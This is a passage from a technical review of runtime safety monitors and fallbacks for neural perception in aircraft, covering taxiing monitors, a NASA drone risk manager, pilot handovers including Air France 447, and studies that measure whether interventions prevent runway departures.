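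Learning can still help to choose the thresholds. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes a shield that replaces a neural controller's command with that of a simple linear controller when the two differ by more than a threshold λ. The method searches for the λ that minimises violations and maximises the share of interventions that were necessary. In the earlier example, rare violations reduced that share to 5%. Because λ is the only tuned number in the finished rule, engineers can check how the rule behaves on either side of it.

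A designer can also confine learning to a region that a verified rule protects. In *Learning When to Act*, the fixed switching threshold provides safety, and the learned part only improves performance inside it. An aircraft could similarly combine a verified last braking point, based on speed, heading and braking ability, with a tuned probability threshold for earlier and gentler action. A poorly tuned threshold would make the aircraft stop too often or react late, but the verified rule would still apply. The rule's inputs must not come from the perception network alone, because a wrong position estimate would also move the last braking point.

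### Thresholds that loosen in service

An operator may relax a threshold after approval, for example to get aircraft off the runway sooner. The safety margin can then shrink gradually, which Denney and Pai call "practical drift". It is hard to notice because each change improves performance and usually causes no accident.

Their invented example concerns taxiing in low visibility. Before deployment, the mechanism that disengages the perception network worked in 24 of 32 tests. The operator then allows a larger deviation before disengagement, and the mechanism fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The estimated probability of running off the side rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. This 49% increase does not change the official risk category. When emergency braking also starts later, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original value.

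The 49% increase overstates the effect of the later disengagement. Most of it arises because the researchers use the same four failures to infer that the centreline markings are obscured more often. The much larger increase results from the later braking, which is the last barrier before the edge.

Denney and Pai recommend that operators keep counting failures against the original requirement after changing the threshold, because counting against the new one would hide the change. They also propose tracking the ratio of current to approved risk over time, so that a steady rise can reveal the drift before an aircraft leaves the runway.

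## Choosing what the aircraft does next: slow, stop, switch sensors, go around or hand over

A threshold determines when to intervene. The choice of action depends mainly on the phase of flight, because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait, while one on final approach has to keep flying.

### What each phase of flight allows

| Phase | Available actions | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Slow down, stop, steer by another sensor | Working brakes, room to stop, and a place where a stationary aircraft does not endanger others |
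| Take-off roll | Abandon the take-off | Enough runway to stop; above a speed calculated before departure, continuing is safer |
| Cruise | Navigate by other sensors, hold, divert | Fuel and an independent position estimate |
| Final approach | Go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away | Fuel for another approach, engine power, a clear path to climb, and height and heading from other sensors |
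| Flight in an aircraft that can hover | Hover, land at once, fly to a landing site | Battery charge and, except for landing at once, a reliable position |

An aircraft that begins a go-around keeps losing height before it climbs. Suppose it approaches at 70 m/s on a 3-degree path, descending at 3.7 m/s. If the engines and controls take 2 s to respond and the aircraft then pulls up at 1 m/s², it loses 7.3 m during the delay and 6.7 m during the pull-up. It will therefore touch the ground if it starts the go-around below 14 m.

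Touching the runway briefly during a go-around may be acceptable, but if perception has failed, the ground below may not be the runway. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft that estimates the runway to be 200 m closer than it is flies about 10 m too low. The height used to decide whether to go around therefore has to come from a source independent of the perception system, such as a radar altimeter.

A go-around also doesn't remove the cause of the low confidence. Glare may have gone by the next approach, but fog will probably still be there ten minutes later. If it is, the aircraft needs either another landing aid or another airport and enough fuel to reach it.

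### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

On the ground, the choice is mostly between slowing and stopping. Cofer's 2020 demonstration, which Collins Aerospace built on Boeing's taxiing platform, had the competing aims of keeping the aircraft on the pavement and avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. Alongside the perception network, three monitors separately estimated the cross-track error with conventional algorithms.

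| Monitor | How it estimates cross-track error | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | First choice |
| Vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant sideways velocity error *b* produces a position error of *bt* after *t* seconds, and a constant acceleration error *a* produces *at*²/2. With a velocity error of 0.05 m/s, the satellite estimate is 2 m off after 40 s. With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the inertial estimate is 2 m off after 20 s and 8 m off after 40 s, so it can bridge only a short gap.

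To limit this drift, the system resets the satellite monitor's position using the vision monitor's estimate. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two. These links make the monitors less independent than they seem. If the vision monitor mistakes an edge marking for the centreline, the reset carries that error into the satellite estimate. The network and the vision monitor both depend on camera images, so the same glare can degrade both.

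#### Selecting the most confident monitor

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, which works only if the monitors' confidence figures are comparable. Suppose the satellite monitor reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the vision monitor 0.8 m. The selector picks the satellite estimate, but if that estimate's true error is three times as large as reported, the vision estimate was better. This selection rule favours any monitor that overstates its confidence, so each monitor needs the same calibration checks as the network.

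The usual alternative in aviation is voting. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), most aircraft carry three or four redundant channels and identify failures by voting. Voting can reject a confident source that disagrees with two others, but it fails when most sources share a fault. The reset in the taxiing system could create such a shared fault.

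#### Normal, slow and halt

The contingency manager issues one of three commands, normal, slow or halt, based on the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping point, which the manager calculates from stored braking profiles. The network controls the aircraft near the centreline. Farther out, the manager commands the aircraft to slow down, and farther still to halt. It also issues a slow or halt command if the predicted stopping point is too far from the centreline.

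Slowing shortens the stopping distance. Cofer adds that it also gives the network time to improve its estimate and allows the monitor's uncertainty to decrease. Whether the extra time helps depends on which monitor is in use. The vision monitor may find the centreline again after a few seconds, but an inertial estimate only gets worse with time. If the inertial monitor is the only one left, slowing down just to wait for a better estimate makes little sense.

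The training-data check that governs recovery can leave a stopped aircraft stranded, because its view barely changes. If it stops in front of an unfamiliar shadow, the check may keep failing until the sun moves, and someone has to take over or tow the aircraft away. Slowing instead of stopping avoids this problem, because the aircraft can move past the shadow.

#### Generating the decision logic from a specification

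Collins generated the selector's code, like the contingency manager's, from formal specifications and with a proof. One rule might be to select vision if the satellite monitor is unavailable and the vision monitor is available. The proof covers every combination of inputs, including those a tester might not think of.

Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, the manager might guarantee that the aircraft stays on the pavement, assuming that the selected position is within 1 m of the truth. A tool called AGREE then checked whether the components' guarantees satisfied one another's assumptions and together implied the safety requirement. AGREE cannot establish that a real satellite monitor stays within 1 m, because that requires measurements.

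### Tests with badly trained networks

To provoke failures, the Collins team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The talk shows the morning-trained network first without the monitors and then with them, when the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In the noon run, the system issued slow and halt commands based on the predicted cross-track error.

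The published evidence is mostly visual. Collins Aerospace's project page has videos of a network with a simulated defect and of the monitoring system intervening. Cofer's talk gives no success rate, distribution of cross-track errors or count of unnecessary stops. The abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network, and the abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) makes a more general claim about ensuring safe operation. Neither abstract includes measurements.

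The runs suggest that the components work together and can catch a large perception error. They don't show how often the system stops unnecessarily, although avoiding such stops was one of its two design aims. A network trained at the wrong time of day is a convenient test case because it fails often and the designers know why. A network that fails for two seconds at one intersection would be a harder test of the monitors' timing. A test with GPS switched off would show how much the result depends on the preferred monitor.

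### Whether monitors and backups can be simpler than the network

Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network, and the answer depends on the component. Braking is much simpler than steering by camera, and adding up GPS velocities takes a few lines of arithmetic. Engineers can analyse the errors of both with established methods.

The vision monitor is a harder case. Replacing a network with edge detection makes the software easier to inspect, but it is still just as hard to specify what the monitor should do. The training-data check has a similar problem because it has to compare complicated images with many others.

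A satellite monitor that locates the aircraft well enough to catch the network's errors could also steer the aircraft, making the network unnecessary. The network is still useful if it steers more precisely than the monitor can. For example, a monitor accurate to 1 m can detect a 4 m deviation but cannot keep the aircraft close to the centreline. The network also helps where GPS is unreliable. The system needs the network most there, but it also loses its simplest monitor.

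In the air, the backup becomes complicated. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects a plan. Collins tested the system with various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. The backup planner has to find a safe route around other traffic, which is much harder to verify than a brake command.

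That project also found that engineers could analyse some networks directly. A verification tool showed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction when the two were dangerously close. It also revealed a fault in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer considers perception networks the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to state. Camera-based systems therefore most need independent monitors, but some of the same difficulties apply to a monitor that also works from images.

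### NASA's onboard risk manager

The Collins manager handles only the hazard of leaving the pavement. Aircraft in flight face several hazards at once, and the safest response to one may be wrong for another. A NASA risk manager for small drones has to choose between such responses. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes its design, and *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports the later flights.

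The risk manager runs separately from the drone's commercial autopilot and can change the autopilot's flight mode. These are the limits and responses from the later tests:

| Hazard | Trigger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure level of 6 satellites or 10 m position uncertainty | Land at once | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight remaining | Land at once | 1 |
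| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 m) away | Hover | 3 |

A separate geofencing unit continuously predicts the path the drone would follow if it lost all power and fell. If that path crosses the edge of the permitted area, the drone lands at once.

#### Weighing loss of control against harm on the ground

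For loss of control, the system estimates two probabilities. A Bayesian network combines data on the autopilot, motors, battery and wind into the probability that the drone will lose control. A second model predicts where it would fall and the probability that it would kill or seriously injure someone there. That estimate takes account of how many people are present and whether roofs protect them. The 2022 paper combines the two in this table:

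| Probability of losing control | Casualty probability under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once |
| 10–50% | Continue | Assigned landing point | Assigned landing point | Land at once |
| 1–10% | Continue | Assigned landing point | Assigned landing point | Assigned landing point |
| Under 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator or continue |

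During a test flight in March 2022, the probability of losing control was 10% and the probability of a casualty was 31%, so the system recommended flying to the assigned landing point. When the predicted impact point was on the roof of a building a little later, the casualty probability fell to zero and the recommendation changed to "continue".

The table's intervals are so wide that they can produce inconsistent decisions. If the drone has a 49% chance of losing control and a 24% chance of causing a casualty if it does, the overall chance of a casualty is about 12%, yet the table allows it to continue. If those probabilities are 1% and 25%, the chance of a casualty is only 0.25%, yet the drone has to divert. Multiplying the two probabilities and applying one threshold to the product would avoid this, but engineers would need to trust the figures more than they do with a coarse table. The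 team's own experts used their judgement to estimate the probabilities of losing control.

#### Choosing and carrying out one response

The system handles an alert in four steps.

1. The risk assessment function recommends the highest-priority response to the current hazards.
2. A selection function works out its own response from the raw data and gives that precedence if the two differ.
3. An autopilot monitor checks that the autopilot can carry out the response. Hovering requires healthy navigation and velocity data, and flying to a landing point also requires valid coordinates. Landing at once is possible from any flight mode.
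4. The autopilot executes the response automatically, or the pilot intervenes to carry it out.

The aircraft can enter a fallback automatically, but it can return to the planned route only if navigation is healthy, the route is valid and the pilot gives permission. This is stricter than the Collins design, which uses the training-data check to resume. Requiring the pilot's permission prevents repeated switching, but it means every false alarm takes up a pilot's attention.

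#### Flight tests

Before flying, the team tested the risk model on 92 bench cases. The first run exposed a design error, and all the cases passed after the team corrected it. The system only recorded its recommendations in 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, then could command the autopilot in 54 more flights up to October 2023. The pilot could connect or disconnect the system during flight with a switch.

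On flight 097, an eight-rotor drone flew a triangular route past virtual buildings and over virtual crowds. The system twice ordered it to hover near buildings. Over a dense crowd, the system ordered the drone to fly to its assigned landing point and ignored a simultaneous obstacle alert, because hovering has a lower priority than flying to the landing point. Farther on, between two buildings and above another dense crowd, it ordered the drone to land immediately.

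The last two commands show a weakness of fixed priorities. The drone began a new manoeuvre while it was still close to an obstacle, and then started to descend towards the people whose presence had raised the estimated risk. Flying on for a few seconds to empty ground might have been safer, although a controlled descent is safer than a fall. The pilot took over within seconds of each change of mode, so the flight did not show whether the manoeuvres would have ended safely.

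Ancel and colleagues report that the system produced outputs at least once a second and that the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. They add that virtual obstacles and crowds gave good verification results but not full validation. The estimated probability of loss of control was partly artificial. To avoid wrecking the drone, the researchers set a constant wind of 8 m/s in the software instead of impairing the motors or autopilot. This kept the estimate at 10% or more.

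None of these risk estimates used learned perception. The inputs came from satellite navigation, the battery, motors, radio links, wind data and stored maps, and the system measured its distance from obstacles using a map rather than camera images. The flights are evidence that the system can select and execute responses once the hazards are known. Designers could add perception confidence as another input, but the flights did not test how well that would work.

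### Handing control to a pilot

When no automatic response is suitable, the aircraft can hand over to a person. Runtime assurance depends on a trusted fallback, but *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* lists a human controller among the functions that are difficult to verify. A handover makes the person the fallback for the automation, the reverse of the F-16 example, so designers have to assign a failure rate to the handover, as they would for any other component.

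#### The time a handover needs

In the taxiing example, the aircraft needs 2.5 s to brake from 10 m/s. If a remote pilot takes 5 s to notice an alert, understand it and react, the alert has to come 7.5 s before the aircraft reaches the edge. With a heading error of 3 degrees, the aircraft moves 3.9 m sideways in that time, so the alert must come before it is 4.1 m from the centreline. With automatic braking and a 1 s delay, the alert could come as late as 6.2 m from the centreline. With a heading error of 15 degrees, the aircraft would move 19 m sideways in the 7.5 s needed with a remote pilot, more than twice the 8 m from the centreline to the edge.

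On the ground, it is better to stop the aircraft automatically before handing it over to the pilot. NASA's drone does the same in the air by hovering near an obstacle so that the pilot can take control. An aeroplane on approach cannot do this because it has to keep moving while the pilot works out what is wrong. The nearest substitute is to go around automatically and hand over at a safe height.

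NASA's flights give a rough idea of how quickly a remote pilot can act. The pilot usually took over within seconds, but he expected the alerts and knew where on the route they would occur. This evidence comes from flight narratives, not a measured distribution of takeover times. Joby's taxiing missions provide no takeover times because the safety pilot never had to intervene.

#### When the link fails

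A remote pilot can take over only while the radio link works. On flight 115, the telemetry signal from the NASA drone weakened briefly as the drone approached a virtual building. The autopilot's safety function reacted before the risk manager did and turned the drone towards a landing site. After a few seconds, the pilot disconnected the risk manager and made the drone hover. A ground operator told him about the weak signal, and he waited about a minute for it to recover.

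In their 2022 design, Ancel and colleagues specified that the aircraft should hover if it lost its telemetry link, but the autopilot's response was to fly to a landing site. An aircraft with two safety functions therefore needs a rule for which one takes priority. The NASA team later began work on coordinating such functions. A real building, unlike a virtual one, could also block the radio just when the pilot is needed.

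#### When a handover makes things worse

An unnecessary handover can itself cause an accident. Suppose that an uncorrected perception failure causes an accident one time in ten, that a handover prevents 95% of these accidents, and that each handover has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a new one. If one alarm in 20 is real, handovers reduce the average number of accidents per 20 alarms from 0.1 to 0.025. If only one alarm in 200 is real, they increase the average number per 200 alarms from 0.1 to 0.205.

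### Air France 447

A handover after a temporary sensor fault contributed to the loss of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. The aircraft's automation had no learned component, but when data became unreliable, it disconnected and left the pilots to fly, as runtime assurance often prescribes.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, attributes the incorrect speed readings to ice crystals that probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

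| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says that he has the controls |
| 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 s | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree again |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
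| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system reacted as designed when it rejected the air data and disengaged the autopilot. The failure came after this handover. The pilot flying took the controls immediately, but he raised the nose and climbed until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The sensor fault had largely cleared within a minute, but by then the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally, and the crew never recognised the stall.

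The time until the aircraft is stable and the crew understands its condition is therefore a better measure of a successful handover than the time it takes a pilot to grasp the controls. The crew of flight 447 never stabilized the aircraft or understood its condition.

In the safety model BEA describes, crews were expected to respond to an approaching stall within a few seconds, although a pilot is unlikely to meet one more than a few times in a career. The co-pilots had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Perception failures pose a similar problem, because handovers become rarer as a network improves and pilots get less practice at taking over.

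One accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and its timeline omits the many crews who handled similar faults safely. Responsibility for the handover is also in dispute. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeal court overturned the companies' 2023 acquittal in May 2026. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

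### What to show the pilot

The taxiing and drone projects both included displays for the people supervising the aircraft. The Collins architecture had a "synoptic display", a screen that summarises a system's state, but Cofer's talk does not describe what it showed. NASA's ground station showed the remote pilot what the independent monitor was observing and any response it had selected. The two NASA papers do not measure whether the display improved the pilot's decisions.

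A confidence figure alone is probably not enough, because a pilot who sees "72%" does not know what the number refers to or what to do about it. A more useful message would name the problem, the aircraft's action and the source now in use. During taxiing, for example, it could read "Centreline position uncertain. Slowing. Now using GPS." The display could also show the time left before the pilot has to act.

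Flight 447 also shows why guidance based on rejected data should not reappear unannounced. The flight director, a pair of bars that show which way to steer, disappeared after the autopilot disconnected and came back four seconds before the continuous stall warning. The bars then indicated a slight nose-up input. BEA considers it likely that the pilot tried to follow them, although the procedure for unreliable speeds recommends switching them off. On a taxiing aircraft, steering guidance from the camera network should likewise stay off until someone deliberately restores it.

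A display also has to distinguish "no problem" from "unable to tell". As the aircraft fell, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. NASA's risk manager avoids this ambiguity by sending a missing-data message when its inputs are out of date.

False alarms affect how pilots respond to later warnings. The stall warning on flight 447 sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, and BEA thinks this may have led the crew to doubt it. In other speed-sensor incidents that BEA studied, crews often said they had questioned whether the stall warning was relevant. Another alert was sounding at the same time on flight 447, and the crew may not have recognised the stall warning at all.

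## Testing whether interventions make the aircraft safer

Engineers usually score a monitor on stored images with known true values, counting the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. These scores help engineers compare monitors, but they do not measure whether an aircraft that acts on the alarms leaves the runway less often.

### What stored images leave out

Stored images cannot show what would happen after an intervention. If the aircraft brakes, its camera takes the next images from different places than it otherwise would have, but a stored sequence contains the same images whatever the monitor does. An alarm on a stored image also counts as correct even if it would have come too late to stop the aircraft. The score does not include any harm from the fallback, such as a stop on an active runway.

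Perception errors also differ in their consequences. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, compared the starting positions where a perception network made a large error in simulated taxiing with those from which the aircraft eventually left the runway. The two sets overlapped only partly, and changing the error threshold did not remove the mismatch. The aircraft recovered from some positions where the initial error was large, and left the runway from some where it was small. The researchers also trained five versions of the network and treated disagreement between them as a warning. In some dangerous positions all five agreed on a wrong estimate, and in some harmless ones they disagreed.

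Few studies examine what effect an alarm has. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most monitoring studies stop at raising an alarm and do not investigate what the system should do next. Complex vision-based systems often default to a handover or emergency braking, but braking can itself be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores monitors both on the errors they detect and on the accidents they prevent. One of its cases is a drone that must choose an emergency landing site. Wrongly rejecting a safe site does little harm if the drone then picks another safe one, but it increases risk if the only sites left are less safe. Comparing the sites the drone chooses with and without the monitor shows this difference, which a count of wrong rejections would miss.

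### Measures of a successful intervention

The clearest test is to run each scenario twice with the same starting position, weather and disturbances, once with the safety mechanism and once without it. The table gives invented results for 1,000 such pairs.

| | Stays on the runway without the mechanism | Leaves the runway without the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the runway with the mechanism | 895 | 80 |
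| Leaves the runway with the mechanism | 5 | 20 |

The violation rate fell from 10% to 2.5%. The mechanism prevented 80 departures but caused 5 others, for instance by braking hard on a wet surface. A detection score would include the prevented departures but might not include the ones the mechanism caused.

Suppose the mechanism also stopped the aircraft in 45 of the 895 runs that were safe either way. These unnecessary stops make up 36% of the 125 stops that ended safely. They lower the completion rate, the share of runs in which the aircraft reaches its destination, from 90% to 85%. Engineers need the completion rate alongside the violation rate, because keeping the aircraft stationary would prevent all violations without completing any missions.

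Another measure is the time from the alarm to a safe state, such as a standstill on the pavement or a steady climb after a go-around. It has to be shorter than the time the aircraft has left when the alarm sounds. The slowest cases matter more than the average. For example, if the aircraft has 6 s and one alarm in ten takes 8 s to resolve, the response is too slow in those cases even if the average is 3 s. A test should also count mode changes, which He and Schumann's switching rules are meant to limit.

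The number of runs limits how low a violation rate a test can demonstrate. If *n* independent runs produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% after 1,000 runs.

### Discarding doubtful images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the effect of a monitor on Boeing's taxiing system without simulating images. They divided the taxiway into five zones from far left to far right, and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. They ran a version of TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true zone or heading. For example, it recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of the 7,035 images that had one, or 67.5%.

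These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a small model of the whole system. At each move, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random, a simple controller chooses whether to turn, and the aircraft moves to a new zone. The program PRISM calculates the exact probability that an aircraft starting on the centreline will leave the taxiway, by going more than 8 m to the side, or turn more than 35 degrees.

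The monitor, which the researchers call a run-time guard, uses rules about the network's internal activations. The researchers extracted these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images by looking for activation patterns that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One rule has eight conditions and matched 755 images, and the network made such an error on all of them. When a new image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a fail-safe state.

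The guard rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 images. The paper shows the resulting violation probabilities only as graphs, so the last two rows below are calculated from its published model for the first three moves.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position zone estimated correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading zone estimated correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft at the far left estimated to be in the centre | 38.2% | 31.5% |
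| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the probability of leaving the taxiway, because an aircraft on the centreline must make three wrong moves in a row to leave it. On the most likely path, the guard lowers the probabilities of the three moves by 11%, 25% and 35%, making that path 57% less likely. Nearly all the risk is on the right-hand side. Without the guard, the network recognises a leftward heading 96% of the time but a rightward one only 52% of the time.

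The network had estimated the heading zone correctly in 42% of the images the guard rejected. Rejecting a good image does little harm if the next one is usable. In the model, each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether the last one passed, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But an aircraft facing a confusing shadow will probably photograph the same shadow again. If each rejection were followed by another 90% of the time, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%, and the aircraft would abort often.

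Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assumed that the images encountered in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test images, only 398 of which showed the aircraft at the far left. The intervals were narrower with the guard, but the calculation could not go beyond this short horizon within two hours.

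### Keeping a stop available

Discarding an image leaves the aircraft under the network's control. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studied a system that stops using the network entirely after an alarm. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

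Their controller keeps two plans. The normal plan uses the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the network, such as speed, and must end in a recovery set, a set of states where the aircraft can stay safe without perception, such as standing still on the runway. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the alarm sounds one step later, the aircraft has already completed the first step of a fallback that leads to safety.

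In a simulated example of the method, a drone has to cross a busy road and would land if its vision failed. The controller slows the drone at the roadside until it finds a plan that would reach the far side even if vision failed. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to bring the drone down on the road. The monitor in this example was perfect, so the example tests only the planning.

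#### Calibrating the alarm on whole runs

For taxiing, the researchers trained a network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings in the X-Plane simulator, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. In 20 illustrative runs without the fallback, rain began after 20 s, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

The monitor uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images poorly if they are unlike the training data, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score.

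1. Run the aircraft 100 times in randomly varied conditions. A supervisor with access to the true position stops it as soon as the network's error exceeds 1.3 m or 7 degrees.
2. Record the anomaly score at that moment in every run where such an error occurs.
3. Set the alarm so that most of these scores would have triggered it. For a risk tolerance of 10%, the threshold lies near the score that separates the lowest tenth from the rest.

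Taking one score from each run restores the exchangeability that consecutive frames lack, because separate runs can be independent. The probability of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *D*

Here δ is the chosen tolerance, *n* is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault, and *D* measures how much the faults in operation differ from those in calibration. With 49 runs that contained a fault, the middle term is 2%, so if conditions stay the same, a total of 10% requires a tolerance of 8%. A total of 1% requires more than 99 runs with a fault.

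#### Results in the taxi simulator

The researchers tested the system on 900 further runs in which the aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline and braked to a halt after an alarm. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. False alarms, meaning stops in runs where the network's error never exceeded the limits, were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With a guaranteed risk of at most 10%, no aircraft left the runway. When the researchers simulated the stopped runs without the stop, over 80% ended off the runway.

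Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, although the network had exceeded its error limits before almost every stop. Exceeding those limits does not always make the aircraft leave the runway. Sinha and colleagues recognise this and suggest tuning monitors to detect only the errors that lead to failure.

If none of the 900 runs had a violation, the true violation rate is probably below 0.33%. That is much better than the guarantee, which allows one failure in ten runs, far too many for an airline. But the 0.33% applies only to the simulator's weather, which was generated by the same random process in calibration and testing. The simulated aircraft also received its exact speed at all times. It could not return to normal operation after an alarm, so every unnecessary stop ended a run.

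### Predicting which images lead off the runway

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a monitor to detect those errors directly. They first calculated the backward reachable tube, the set of positions and headings from which an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would leave the runway within 10 s if the network kept steering. They approximated this set with a neural network and about a million samples from X-Plane, which took about 15 hours. Simulating a full run from each of a million starting points would have taken about 70 days.

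The tube revealed errors that depended on the light. From some starting points at Grant County International Airport in Washington state, the perception network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dim to cause this mistake, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. From other starting points, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because darkness hid the centreline.

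The researchers labelled an image as a failure if it came from a position inside the tube, then trained a classifier on 240,000 morning and night images from three airports. They tested it on 120,000 evening images from the same airports and two new ones, Newark and San Francisco. They used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, with a target of catching 99.5% of failures. They calibrated the threshold on failure images only, so that the guarantee would apply to the share of failures caught.

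| Alarm threshold | Failures caught, average | Images classified correctly, average | San Francisco in clear weather: failures caught | San Francisco in clear weather: images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value of 0.5 | 98.0% | 94.3% | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 67.0% |

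The threshold calibrated on the training conditions fell slightly short of its target, which was possible because the time of day and some of the airports had changed. Recalibration reached the target, but it needs labelled images from the new conditions. At San Francisco, recalibration caught half a percentage point more of the failures but lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, and the classifier then raised a false alarm on roughly 28% of all images.

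#### What slowing down achieved

The researchers linked the classifier to a fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image and restores normal control when an image is not flagged. With this fallback, the share of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway fell by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. In some of the remaining failures, the aircraft starts so close to the runway's edge, or pointed so sharply towards it, that it cannot turn back in time.

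These percentages count every starting state equally, however rarely an aircraft would be in it, so they are not accident probabilities. The braking is also very gentle. The system processed 25 images a second, so an aircraft with an alarm on every image would take 20 s and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s, and would still be moving at 2.5 m/s after 10 s. If the researchers kept their 10-second horizon when they calculated the effect of the fallback, an aircraft starting in some of the states they count as safe may still leave the runway after those 10 seconds. Repeating the calculation with a longer horizon would show whether it does.

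Another version of the fallback replaced the network's estimates with satellite navigation whenever the classifier raised an alarm. This also reduced the number of failing states, but the simulation drew a new random satellite error at each moment. The steering tends to average out such errors, whereas real satellite errors often persist for many seconds and can push the aircraft steadily to one side.

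The study does not report the number of unnecessary slowdowns per taxi run, but they would probably be frequent at San Francisco's false-alarm rate. The extra computation needed to run the classifier and the fallback reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 updates a second.

### Choosing where a drone lands

Stopping is a simple fallback, but a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city needs learned perception to choose where to land. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) presents a system for doing this. A network labels each pixel of a camera image taken from a height of about 50 m as road, building, car, tree, person or another category. The system then looks for sites with no road, car or building within a safety radius and ranks them by estimated hazard. A person nearby does not rule out a site, because the drone comes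 down by parachute.

The monitor checks the best site first. If the monitor rejects it, the drone considers the next one, and if no site passes, it opens its parachute where it is. The researchers compared three monitors:

- One repeats the labelling at full resolution around the proposed site. The first pass uses a reduced image, because processing the whole image at full resolution takes about a minute.
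- Another adds a rule for doubtful pixels. If the network cannot decide between "tree" and "person", the pixel counts as safe, but doubt between "tree" and "road" rules out the site.
- The third runs the network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the results vary.

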